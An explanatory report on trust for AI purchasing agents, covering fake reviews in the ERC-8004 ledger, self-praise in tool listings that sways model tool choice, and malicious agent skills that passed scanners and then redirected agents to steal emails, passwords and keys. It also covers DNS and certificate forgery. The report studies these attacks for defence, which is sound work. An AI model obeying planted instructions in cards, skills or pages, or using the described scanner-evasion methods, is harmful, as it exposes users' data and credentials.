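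Repeat purchases made up most of the Ethereum payments in the AgentValve study, so stored answers from earlier lookups might keep much routine trade going through an outage. They don't help with a supplier the agent has never looked up. The purchasing agent that needs $4,000 of server parts from a new supplier must wait, ask a person, or find a seller that will take a small deposit.

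## Whether false reviews and descriptions can be kept out of agent ratings

Stored answers and test queries help an agent when a trust service goes down or breaks, but not when the service works and computes its scores from false reviews. The best evidence on how common false reviews are comes from ERC-8004, the open rating ledger, because anyone can download every review on it.

Xiong and colleagues collected all identity and feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three busiest blockchains for ERC-8004, from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also gathered the files behind the records, the fees and the x402 payments. They then asked whether a buyer could rely on an agent's average score, which they said would have to meet four conditions:

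1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile reviewers can't move the score as they like.
3. Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than anyone could gain from it.

Scores on the ledger met none of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
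| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

### Ratings without a common scale or evidence

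Filtering ratings by tag, as the ledger's designers intended, doesn't guarantee a common scale. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a mean of 37, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Averaging them counts a perfect 5 out of 5 the same as 5 out of 100. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures.

Reviewers can attach a proof of payment or a link to the task the agent did, but hardly any do. On Base, about 94% of reviewers sent no one the type of payment that x402 uses during the study, and they wrote 95% of the feedback. This doesn't prove that their reviews are false, since some may have paid in another way, used a free service or just tested whether the agent responds, but a buyer has no easy way to check them.

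Few reviews include a declared proof of payment, and those that do are no more reliable, because the contract doesn't verify the proof and a reviewer can enter any payment reference. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the records with a declared payment, the same share as for records with no evidence.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

The researchers flagged reviewers by tracing who funded their wallets. A new wallet can't post a review until someone sends it a little of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee. The researchers found the wallet that first funded each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that funder, and so on back to a root wallet. They treated reviewers with the same root as a possible coordinated campaign, even if they were active on different blockchains.

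This method can flag innocent people because unrelated wallets can share a funder. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, which often use ordinary wallets. A wallet app that gives new users a few cents would create the same false link. A company that funds separate wallets for its purchasing agents would also cause them to be linked, although their reviews would come from one owner. The method can also miss swindlers who fund each wallet from a different source.

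In some cases, the flagged reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback there, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of their reviews. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Independent customers are unlikely to have behaved this way. But these cases don't show that all the flagged reviewers on Base were coordinated, so the 90.6% figure remains less certain than the behaviour of the 80 wallets.

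The purpose of these reviews is often unclear. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviews usually lowered the scores of agents that also had other reviews, by a median of 9.1 points. On Base, reviewers had rated 11,800 agents that had no registration file, so buyers could not have hired them from their entries. Much of this activity may be meant to test software automatically or earn rewards for using the ledger, rather than to fool buyers.

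Ethereum looks more worrying. Buyers there would be most likely to hire the 253 rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, and 81% of these had flagged reviews. Among those that also had other reviews, the flagged ones raised an agent's score by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues leave open whether anyone has lost money as a result.

More recent figures, which don't rely on the funding test, also show how few addresses write the feedback. By 1 September 2026, Shen and colleagues had counted 505,567 feedback entries on 16 blockchains from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 entries, and on Gnosis, a smaller chain, one address had written all the feedback. Mistakes may also stay in the record for a long time. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*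 (2026) found no revocations among 980 records.

Shen and colleagues argue that a registry whose feedback comes from a few dozen addresses is no more reassuring than an empty one. That seems too strong if one of the addresses belongs to a careful monitoring company, but the buyer needs to know which one. If one company writes most of the feedback, a fault in its software affects nearly every score.

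### Why an average is easy to move

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone adds one rating of *v*. The new average is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). To bring it to a target *t*, the new rating has to be

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

If the parts supplier has 20 ratings that average 80, a single rating of 290 would raise the average to 90, since 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. A rival could bring the average down to zero with a rating of −1,600. ERC-8004 accepts both, because it allows any value up to 10³⁸ in either direction. A long record of honest reviews doesn't protect an agent, since the attacker can enter a larger number. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

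A limit on the scale stops this attack but not a slower one. If no rating can exceed a ceiling *c*, the attacker adds *k* ratings at the ceiling until the average reaches the target:

(*nm* + *kc*)/(*n* + *k*) = *t*, which gives *k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*c* − *t*).

The attacker rounds *k*, the number of top ratings needed, up to a whole number. If an agent has 20 ratings that average 80 and the maximum rating is 100, raising the average to 90 takes 20 × 10/10, or 20 top ratings. Together they would cost about 5 cents at the median fee on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum.

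Most agents are even easier to promote because they have few ratings. The average rated agent had two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. An agent with one rating of 80 needs only one rating of 100 to reach 90. When Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

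The fourth condition therefore also fails. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the fee for one review. A swindler hoping for a $4,000 order has far more to gain.

### When a median helps

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median, which is the middle rating when all of them are in order, or with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. A single enormous rating can't move the median far, because it counts as only one rating above the middle. To push the median beyond the range of the honest ratings, an attacker needs at least as many ratings as the honest reviewers have given.

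Using the median rating instead of the average helps protect agents with many honest reviews. Suppose all 1,552 ratings of the most-reviewed agent were honest. On a scale of 0 to 100, an attacker could bring its average below 90 with 171 ratings of zero, which would cost about 46 cents on Base at $0.0027 each. Controlling the median would take 1,553 ratings, about nine times as many, but would still cost only about $4.

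When there are fewer ratings, the median can be as easy to manipulate as the average. If all 20 of the supplier's honest ratings are 80, it takes 20 false ratings of 100 to raise the median to 90, the same number as for the average. If ten honest buyers gave 60 and ten gave 100, the median is also 80, but one false rating of 100 raises it to 100.

A median is an obstacle only if each vote costs money. The service has to count each reviewer once, because one reviewer on Base posted 1,181 records about the same agent. An attacker then needs a separate identity for every vote. If each identity cost $5, outvoting 1,552 honest reviewers would cost $7,765, which would deter someone hoping to steal $4,000. Outvoting 20 would cost only $105. To make the fraud unprofitable against 20 reviewers, an identity would have to cost about $190, and the swindler must not be able to reuse it to promote other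 sellers. Few honest customers would pay that much to review a supplier. If the seller has no honest reviews, one false review sets the median, so an identity would have to cost as much as the seller could steal. AgentValve's entry fee works similarly, charging a new seller a dollar for every dollar of starting trust.

### How sellers sway agents with their own words

Like reviews, agent cards and tool descriptions influence an agent's choice. Sellers write these themselves, and the language model reads them before it decides whom to use, so a seller with a persuasive enough description may not need a false review.

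*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reported that adding one sentence of self-praise to a tool's description made two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, use the tool more than seven times as often as identical tools without the sentence.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of ordinary sales talk separately from that of useful information. In each trial, a model read a request and two tool listings and had to call one tool. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's listing raised how often it was chosen from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini. This praise contained no facts but worked at least as well as a technical specification that the agent could have checked. The order of the listings had an even larger effect. When the listings were identical, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than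 the second. In an earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second more often.

Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. This never happened when the tool covered the wrong region or language. But when a numerical limit made the tool unsuitable, such as a maximum file size that was too small, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. A purchasing agent could similarly choose a supplier that praises itself highly but can't deliver enough parts. Both models in the main study are small, and praise may affect larger or newer ones less.

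Wang compared several defences. A warning in the model's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners clearly changed the behaviour of only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five. Changing the listing itself did more to prevent wrong choices. GPT-5.4-nano chose the suitable tool 88% of the time when the registry showed numerical limits in separate fields without sales text, and 49% of the time when the limits were in prose next to praise. Wang recommends that registries use such fields, hide sales text from agents and shuffle the order of listings.

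Registries have to make these changes because sellers have little reason to stop adding praise themselves. A seller that adds praise wins business whatever its competitors do. If they all add it, their shares of business stay the same, and agents have more text to read but no more information. A seller can also enter a false delivery limit in a field as easily as it can make a false boast, and Wang did not test ways to verify field entries.

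In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for manipulation in real agent cards. They checked 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid A2A cards. Two people judged 282 of these harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained instructions for agents to make its service their top recommendation for certain tasks. A digital signature would not have prevented this, because the publisher could have signed the card.

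The researchers also built a screening system in which a separate language model, with no access to tools, judges each card before the purchasing agent reads it. When they inserted manipulations into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged one of 60 unchanged cards. Results on the 310 cards from the internet varied much more between models:

| Screening model | Suspicious or malicious cards caught (of 28) | Harmless cards wrongly flagged (of 282) |
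|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

A registry that blocked every card flagged by Claude Haiku 4.5 would have caught every bad card and turned away almost half the honest sellers. An established seller might survive a wrong flag, since regular customers already know its address, but nobody might ever find a new seller. A better registry would ask a person to review flagged cards, or hide the suspicious sentences and show agents the remaining facts.

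### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

The easiest remedy is a standard set of scales. Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction (whether a high number is good). The contract would reject values outside the range. This would put almost no burden on new sellers. It would prevent the rating of 290 and the confusion between scores out of 5 and out of 100, but it would not prevent 20 false ratings of 100.

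The contract could go further and require proof of payment, accepting a review only if the reviewer had already paid the agent. This would exclude the 80 wallets on Base if they never bought anything. It would also exclude people who tried a free service, tested whether an agent was online or paid by card. Many blockchain payments would also be hard to match to the agent. Of 669 feedback records on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to payments into one shared escrow contract, which holds the money and later passes it to the seller. A rule that looked only for payments to the agent's own wallet would have rejected nearly all of these records.

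A seller can also buy from itself. If it controls both wallets, it gets the money back and loses only the fees. Shen and colleagues found that payments already circulate this way, though not necessarily to support reviews. On 4 December 2025, x402 payments through one contract on Base came to $103,687, and at least 42% of that was the same money passing from wallet to wallet. If a marketplace took 5% of each sale, $4,000 of fake sales would cost the seller $200, but honest sellers would pay the same commission.

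One defence against false reviews is to count only payments that connect to people the buyer already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) computes a seller's rating from chains of past payments that link the seller to the buyer's trusted network. A swindler's payments to itself then count for little unless somebody in that network has also dealt with the swindler. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under collaborative filtering, which recommends sellers that similar buyers have used. The payments in the data averaged only about nine cents, so the result may not carry over to large orders. Honest newcomers and swindlers alike get no useful rating if they have no links to the buyer's network.

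Stakes are another way to make false reviews expensive. A reviewer leaves a deposit and loses it if someone proves the review false. At $200 per review, 20 false reviews would put $4,000 at risk, while an honest reviewer would get the money back. But someone has to settle disputes, and whoever does becomes a new shared trust service, which may have to decide whether a box of server parts arrived and whether the parts worked. A small company might hesitate to risk $200 to complain about a $40 order, especially if the seller can afford to dispute every bad review. Stakes would also reduce the number of honest reviews, which hurts new sellers most because established ones already have plenty.

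A service can instead rate the reviewers and give more weight to those with a good record. Reviews from a thousand new wallets would then have little influence. But a new seller's first customers may be new reviewers too, and their honest praise would add almost nothing to the seller's rating. The seller would need a review from an established reviewer, who might be slow to give one or want to be paid for it.

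Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. Twenty honest customers who bought their cryptocurrency on the same exchange might then count as one. Exempting exchanges would let a swindler avoid the limit by funding a thousand wallets through an exchange. Requiring proof that each reviewer is a different person would avoid this problem, but honest customers would lose some privacy, and a swindler could still pay real people to lend their identities.

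The strictest filters leave most agents without a score. On Base, removing the flagged reviews left almost 87% of rated agents unscored, and some of them may well be honest and competent. A trust service should therefore report missing evidence separately from bad evidence, so that agents don't treat a new supplier as a known swindler. It should also report how many reviews are backed by a payment it has verified. The buyer can then start with a small order that it can afford to lose. If the parts arrive, the new supplier gets its first review backed by a real payment.

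## Whether a safety verdict still describes what the agent runs

Agents need a safety verdict before they install anything, often before any user has left a review. New software may get access to a company's files and passwords the first time an agent runs it, so it is harder to try cautiously than a new supplier, where a buyer can limit the risk by placing a small order.

Much of this software now comes as agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that tell an agent how to do a particular task. The purchasing agent might have one skill for comparing quotes and another for filing orders. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent keeps only each skill's name and description in its context and loads the full instructions when a task calls for them. The agent then follows them with whatever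 access to files, commands and the network its user has allowed.

### How one verdict reaches every installation

Users can get skills from marketplaces. The largest one in *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is skills.sh, which is owned by the cloud company Vercel and listed over 1.3 million skills on 18 October 2026. Another, ClawHub, had over 67,000 in May. Skills.sh shows reports from three outside scanners, Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. ClawHub uses a pattern check, the malware service VirusTotal and NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector to help decide what to publish. Some scanners only search for suspicious patterns, while others can also have a language model read a skill's instructions.

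Thousands of companies may rely on the same verdict about a skill, but they may not all install the version that the scanner read. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub distributes its own copies of skills, while skills.sh downloads them from their authors' GitHub repositories. When the researchers collected skills in early 2026, 21,800 marketplace skills were no longer at their listed location. Updates are also common. Of the more than 60,000 skills that the security company ESET had scanned, 28% were new versions of existing ones.

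### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless test skill that offered to design web pages with a Google tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked it safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on skills.sh. The skill's files contained nothing malicious, but they referred agents to documentation on a website that AIR controlled. The link at first led to the tool's genuine documentation. After people installed the skill, AIR changed the page, and agents that followed the new version sent AIR their users' email addresses.

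The scanners had judged the files correctly, and the files didn't change. But the agents' behaviour also depended on an outside page that its owner could rewrite at any time. Reading the skill more closely would probably not have helped. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions, and that only the address was wrong.

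AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. AIR is the only source for these claims, and its report also promoted the managed skill marketplace it was launching. The evidence for the method is better. Hoppe traced the skill's acceptance into a popular collection on GitHub, where the file was still available in September. Three weeks before AIR's report, another security firm, Trail of Bits, got past Cisco's scanner, ClawHub's detector and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

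### Skills that changed after people had installed them

Criminals used a similar delay in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, published under a look-alike name. The copies had installations on skills.sh by 5 July, when their files still matched the originals, so a scanner would have correctly passed them that day. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The copies kept their listings and their growing installation counts.

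By 2 August the counts added up to more than 1.7 million. This total combines several skills that refer to one another, and one user can install a skill repeatedly, so it is not the number of victims. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. One likely reason is that the packages contained the malicious code, while the skills only told agents where to fetch it.

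A stranger can also take over a skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills in seven abandoned GitHub repositories (project folders) whose addresses somebody else could have claimed. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this. The median affected skill on skills.sh had 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

A second skill can make the first one unsafe even when no file changes. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies login keys to a shared folder, and another author's debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. A scanner that examines one skill at a time may pass both. The researchers found two such combinations among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories.

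### How often scanners are wrong

Most skills are probably not malicious, though nobody has a reliable count. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small language model picked out the five passages in each skill that drew most of its attention, and a larger model judged them. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, about one in a thousand of all the skills scanned. The true share is higher, because the researchers set the detector to flag few skills and excluded 121 disputed cases.

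VirusTotal has analysed 35,878 submitted skills. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is about skills that deceive the people who check them. Submissions are not a random sample of what agents install, so they can't show how common such skills are.

If malicious skills are rare, even a scanner with a modest false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's scanner, without a language model, on the skills at one small company. It cleared 15, marked 23 "caution" and 15 "do not install". Almost all of the skills marked "do not install" were official plugins from software vendors. One contained a warning against malicious instructions, and the scanner mistook the warning's example for an attack. An automatic block would have removed about a third of the plugins that came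 with the company's tools. If a marketplace enforced the same verdicts, every company that used the plugins could lose them at once.

Larger tests use benchmarks, which are collections of skills with known labels. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught 97.0% of harmful skills in SkillTrustBench but wrongly flagged 53.7% of benign ones. On 556 cases from the same benchmark, Gandhi and colleagues report that their own scanner caught 95.9% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% of benign ones, while another scanner, SkillSieve, caught 55.4% and wrongly flagged 0.6%. Each paper promotes its own scanner over competing ones, so outsiders need to confirm the results for those two tools.

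If a share *p* of skills is harmful, and a scanner catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is *pr*/[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. The table applies these rates to 10,000 skills, 100 of them harmful:

| Scanner | Harmful skills caught (of 100) | Benign skills flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's, with a language model | 97 | 5,314 | 1.8% |
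| Gandhi and colleagues' | 96 | 418 | 19% |
| SkillSieve | 55 | 59 | 48% |

If only one skill in a thousand were harmful, 8% of SkillSieve's flags would be correct. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would mostly block skills by honest authors.

The benchmark probably overstates Cisco's false alarms on ordinary skills. In Holzbauer and colleagues' study, Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of the skills from skills.sh. If nearly all the skills from that site were benign, the scanner's false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 14%. Results vary widely with the scanner and the sample. *SkillGate* (2026) tested 1,500 benign skill files and found false-alarm rates of 50.4% for one scanner, 17.4% for another and 1.1% for its own. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but its researchers generated them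 for the test and say real ones would be harder.

Scanners also often flag safeguards. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) found that when Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners ran without a language model, 23% to 29% of their flags fell on instructions that tighten human oversight of the agent. Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.6% of the instructions that loosen oversight, and NVIDIA's flagged 28%. An author who adds a safeguard may therefore get a worse verdict than one who leaves it out.

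Checking a skill against the project around it can clear up many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues did this for 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, comparing each skill with the documentation and code in its repository. Only 15, or 0.5%, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers separately examined 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. But an attacker can also supply a convincing project. The malicious Paperclip skills were in a full copy of the real project, so they might well have passed this test.

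### Tying the verdict to exact content

To record which version of a skill it checked, a scanner can use the kind of fingerprint that ANS uses in its log. The scanner computes a fingerprint of each file in the skill, lists these in a fixed order, computes a fingerprint of the list and signs the result together with its verdict. Before loading the skill, the agent repeats the calculation on its own copy. If its result doesn't match the signed one, the agent should treat the skill as unchecked.

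The same method is weak when a service uses it only to block known bad files. VirusTotal (2026) describes a plugin for agents with an optional hard block, which covers only exact files that VirusTotal has already flagged. An attacker can escape this block by changing one character, whereas an approved skill would lose its approval after the same change. By default, the plugin also fails open when VirusTotal is unreachable.

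Fingerprints don't reveal every change that matters:

| What changes after the scan | Would the skill's fingerprint change? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files, as with the Paperclip copies | Yes | A scan of the new version |
| The owner of its repository | Only if the new owner alters the files | A check on who publishes updates |
| An outside page, as with AIR's skill | No | Fixed copies of outside instructions |
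| The other skills on the same agent | No | A check of the whole set |
| What the scanner can recognise | No | A repeat scan |

A marketplace could cover outside content by requiring each skill to include its setup instructions and list the exact version and fingerprint of every program it installs. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep unchangeable snapshots of skills. Scanners can also flag any skill that tells an agent to run whatever it finds at an address whose contents can change. This rule will flag some honest skills, though Gandhi and colleagues count such an instruction as a weakness even if the skill's author means well. Fixed versions also miss security fixes until someone updates the list and the scanner checks it again.

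Some content can't stay fixed. For example, the purchasing agent has to read live pages to get today's prices. Its permissions should still prevent instructions on those pages from making it install software or redirect payments. The software that runs the agent should enforce those limits, since the language model may treat the page's text as legitimate instructions.

### Repeat scans, expiry and withdrawal

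If a marketplace rescans a skill every *T* hours and someone changes it at a random moment, the new version goes unchecked for *T*/2 hours on average and *T* at most. Cost shouldn't prevent daily scans. Etteib and colleagues spent an estimated $34 on the model that judged their 134,934 skills. At that rate, one pass over the 1.3 million skills on skills.sh would cost about $330. Comparing every skill with its repository would cost roughly $12,600, at Holzbauer and colleagues' price of about one cent each.

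A daily scan would have examined the altered Paperclip skills by 12 July, but it might not have recognised them as malicious. Etteib and colleagues found that NVIDIA's scanner caught 13 of the 65 malicious skills in a reviewed sample, and Cisco's caught 10. The sample probably makes both scanners look worse than they are, because the researchers drew it from skills their own methods had flagged. Outside pages are even harder to recheck, because a website can show different pages to a scanner and an agent.

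An expiry date protects agents if the repeat scan never happens, because a one-day verdict can't be used to approve a skill a month later. But AIR could still have changed its page a minute after a fresh scan. As with any stored answer, short lifetimes also leave agents without valid verdicts during an outage.

A marketplace can withdraw a malicious skill quickly once somebody discovers it. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. However, users who had already installed the copies still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. An agent could avoid this by checking for a withdrawal each time it loads a skill instead of only at installation.

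That check would also let one mistaken withdrawal disable an official tool for everyone. To limit the damage, a marketplace could withdraw only the flagged version and let agents return to the last approved one, if that version doesn't have the same fault. Authors also need a way to appeal. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library whose maintainers publish their scan results, a list of known false alarms, and a way to contest findings. The latest report has 988 findings across 163 skills. One common false alarm is a skill reading its own access key to call its own service, which some rules flag as theft.

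If a person reviews a flag before the marketplace withdraws a widely used skill, the skill keeps running during the review, even if it is malicious. The delay is probably acceptable for a skill that only formats reports. If the skill can spend money or read passwords, it seems safer to suspend the flagged version first and have someone review it within hours.

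## Whether agents can detect a forged service or certificate

A safety verdict or withdrawal notice protects an agent only if it comes from the real service. An attacker who can pose as the service can forge either one without having to fool the service's scanner or post false reviews.

The purchasing agent reaches a rating service in much the same way as it reaches a supplier. An impostor can get in at several points along the way, and a different signature or record protects each of these points.

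| Point | How an impostor gets in | What can expose the forgery | What it doesn't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | A false DNS answer leads to the attacker's server | A DNSSEC signature on the answer | Changes by someone who has hijacked the domain owner's account |
| Certificate | The attacker's server presents a certificate for the real name | An authority's signature and an entry in a transparency log | A false certificate that an authority signed and nobody noticed in the log |
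| Agent card | A copied card gives a different endpoint | The publisher's signature on the card | A card that a swindler signed with their own key |
| Registry entry | An entry poses as a known provider | Proof that the publisher controls the domain, as in ANS | A look-alike domain that the swindler really owns |

An attacker usually has to beat two of these protections at once. A false DNS answer can lead an agent to the wrong server, but that server still needs a certificate for the right name. A forged or stolen certificate is useless unless the attacker can also divert the agent's traffic.

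### How one false address reaches everybody

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a fast way to plant false addresses in DNS resolvers, an attack known as cache poisoning. A resolver normally sends its question without a signature. It accepts the first reply that matches the question and carries the right transaction number, one of 65,536. An attacker who can't see the question can send many replies with guessed numbers, hoping that a correct guess arrives before the real reply.

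Engineers had known about this weakness for years, but it seemed manageable because once the resolver has stored the real answer, the attacker has to wait, often for hours, until that answer expires.

Kaminsky's method avoids the wait by asking the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver has no stored answer for any of them, so each query starts a new race between the forged reply and the real one. The forged reply also includes a false address for the servers responsible for all of example.com. If the resolver accepts one forged reply, it sends later queries about the domain to the attacker and passes the attacker's answers to everyone it serves.

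If the attacker can send 100 guesses before each real reply arrives, the chance of winning one race is 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. The chance of winning at least one of *n* races is 1 − (1 − 100/65,536)ⁿ. The latter passes one half after 454 races, which take less than five seconds at 100 races per second.

Kaminsky reported the flaw privately to the makers of DNS software, and many of them released a fix together on 8 July 2008. A fixed resolver sends each question from a random port, a number that identifies one of a computer's connections, and the reply has to come back to that port. Because the resolver can choose from about 64,000 ports, the attacker in the example would need about 29 million races, which would take more than three days at the same speed.

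The repair makes a forgery harder to plant, but it doesn't help the resolver recognise one. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Tsinghua University found a way to discover the port first and then guess the transaction number, which made the attack practical again on many resolvers. DNSSEC lets a resolver recognise a forgery, because the attacker can't produce the domain's signature. But it works only if the domain's owner has turned it on, and most owners have not.

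If 10,000 agents use one poisoned resolver, they all get the same false address. The certificate check should usually stop them from connecting. A poisoned answer could also mislead certificate authorities, so they now repeat their checks of domain control from several network locations.

### The DigiNotar forgeries

The certificate check failed on a large scale in 2011, after an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch interior ministry, found that the intruder got in on 17 June through web servers running outdated software and later reached all the servers DigiNotar used to sign certificates. From 10 July the intruder produced at least 531 false certificates, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA.

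DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find. It didn't tell browser makers or the Dutch government, and it missed a certificate that covered Google's sites, including Gmail. In August somebody used this certificate to intercept traffic in Iran.

Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers had queried DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. The queries came from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The server returned "good" because it did so for any certificate not on its revocation list, even one that DigiNotar had no record of issuing.

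In late August an Iranian user wrote on a Google help forum that Chrome would not open Gmail. Google had built into Chrome a short list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browsers without such a list accepted the certificate without warning. The interception therefore came to light only because Chrome had the list and a user reported the error.

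Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but most browsers accept a certificate for any site from any authority on their list, because a certificate doesn't show which authority the site's owner chose. An owner can now publish a DNS record that names its chosen authorities, and other authorities must refuse to issue certificates for that domain. This stops an honest authority from issuing a certificate by mistake, but an intruder who controls an authority's signing servers can ignore the record.

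DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government's websites and computer systems. Fox-IT found no false certificates among these, but it couldn't rule them out because the intruder had also reached the servers that signed them and had tampered with logs. On 3 September the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar. Public bodies then had to quickly replace their certificates, including those for DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for taxes and other services. If browsers had blocked DigiNotar at once, many residents could not have reached these services securely, so the government asked Microsoft to delay its blocking update in the Netherlands. Microsoft held it back for about a week, during which Dutch computers continued to trust DigiNotar even though the break-in was publicly known. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

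### How transparency logs changed detection

Partly in response, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley of Google designed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs like those ANS later adopted. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to publishing the entry, typically within 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without valid timestamps, normally from at least two logs, so that a certificate still becomes public if one log's operator withholds it. Chrome began requiring this for new certificates in 2018, Apple later that year, and Firefox in 2025.

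The logs don't check whether a certificate is genuine, so they accept false ones too. But logging makes a false certificate more likely to be discovered. Under these rules, an intruder at DigiNotar would have had to choose between a certificate that browsers rejected and one that Google could find in a public log within about a day.

Logging certificates helps only if someone checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which runs a service that watches the logs for its customers, admitted that it had missed them. A small rating service for agents could easily make the same mistake.

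### The eMudhra keys

In October 2026, the problem was a certificate authority's own keys. An authority normally keeps its root key offline and uses it to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys sign customers' certificates. Anyone with an intermediate's private key can generally sign a certificate for any website.

Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that the Indian certificate authority eMudhra created 24 intermediate certificates on 30 April 2025, and that eight of them had private keys anyone could work out. Six of the eight could sign certificates for websites and two for software publishers. In May 2025 another authority, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight. It issued a second certificate for each key, so programs that trusted Sectigo's root would accept the keys too.

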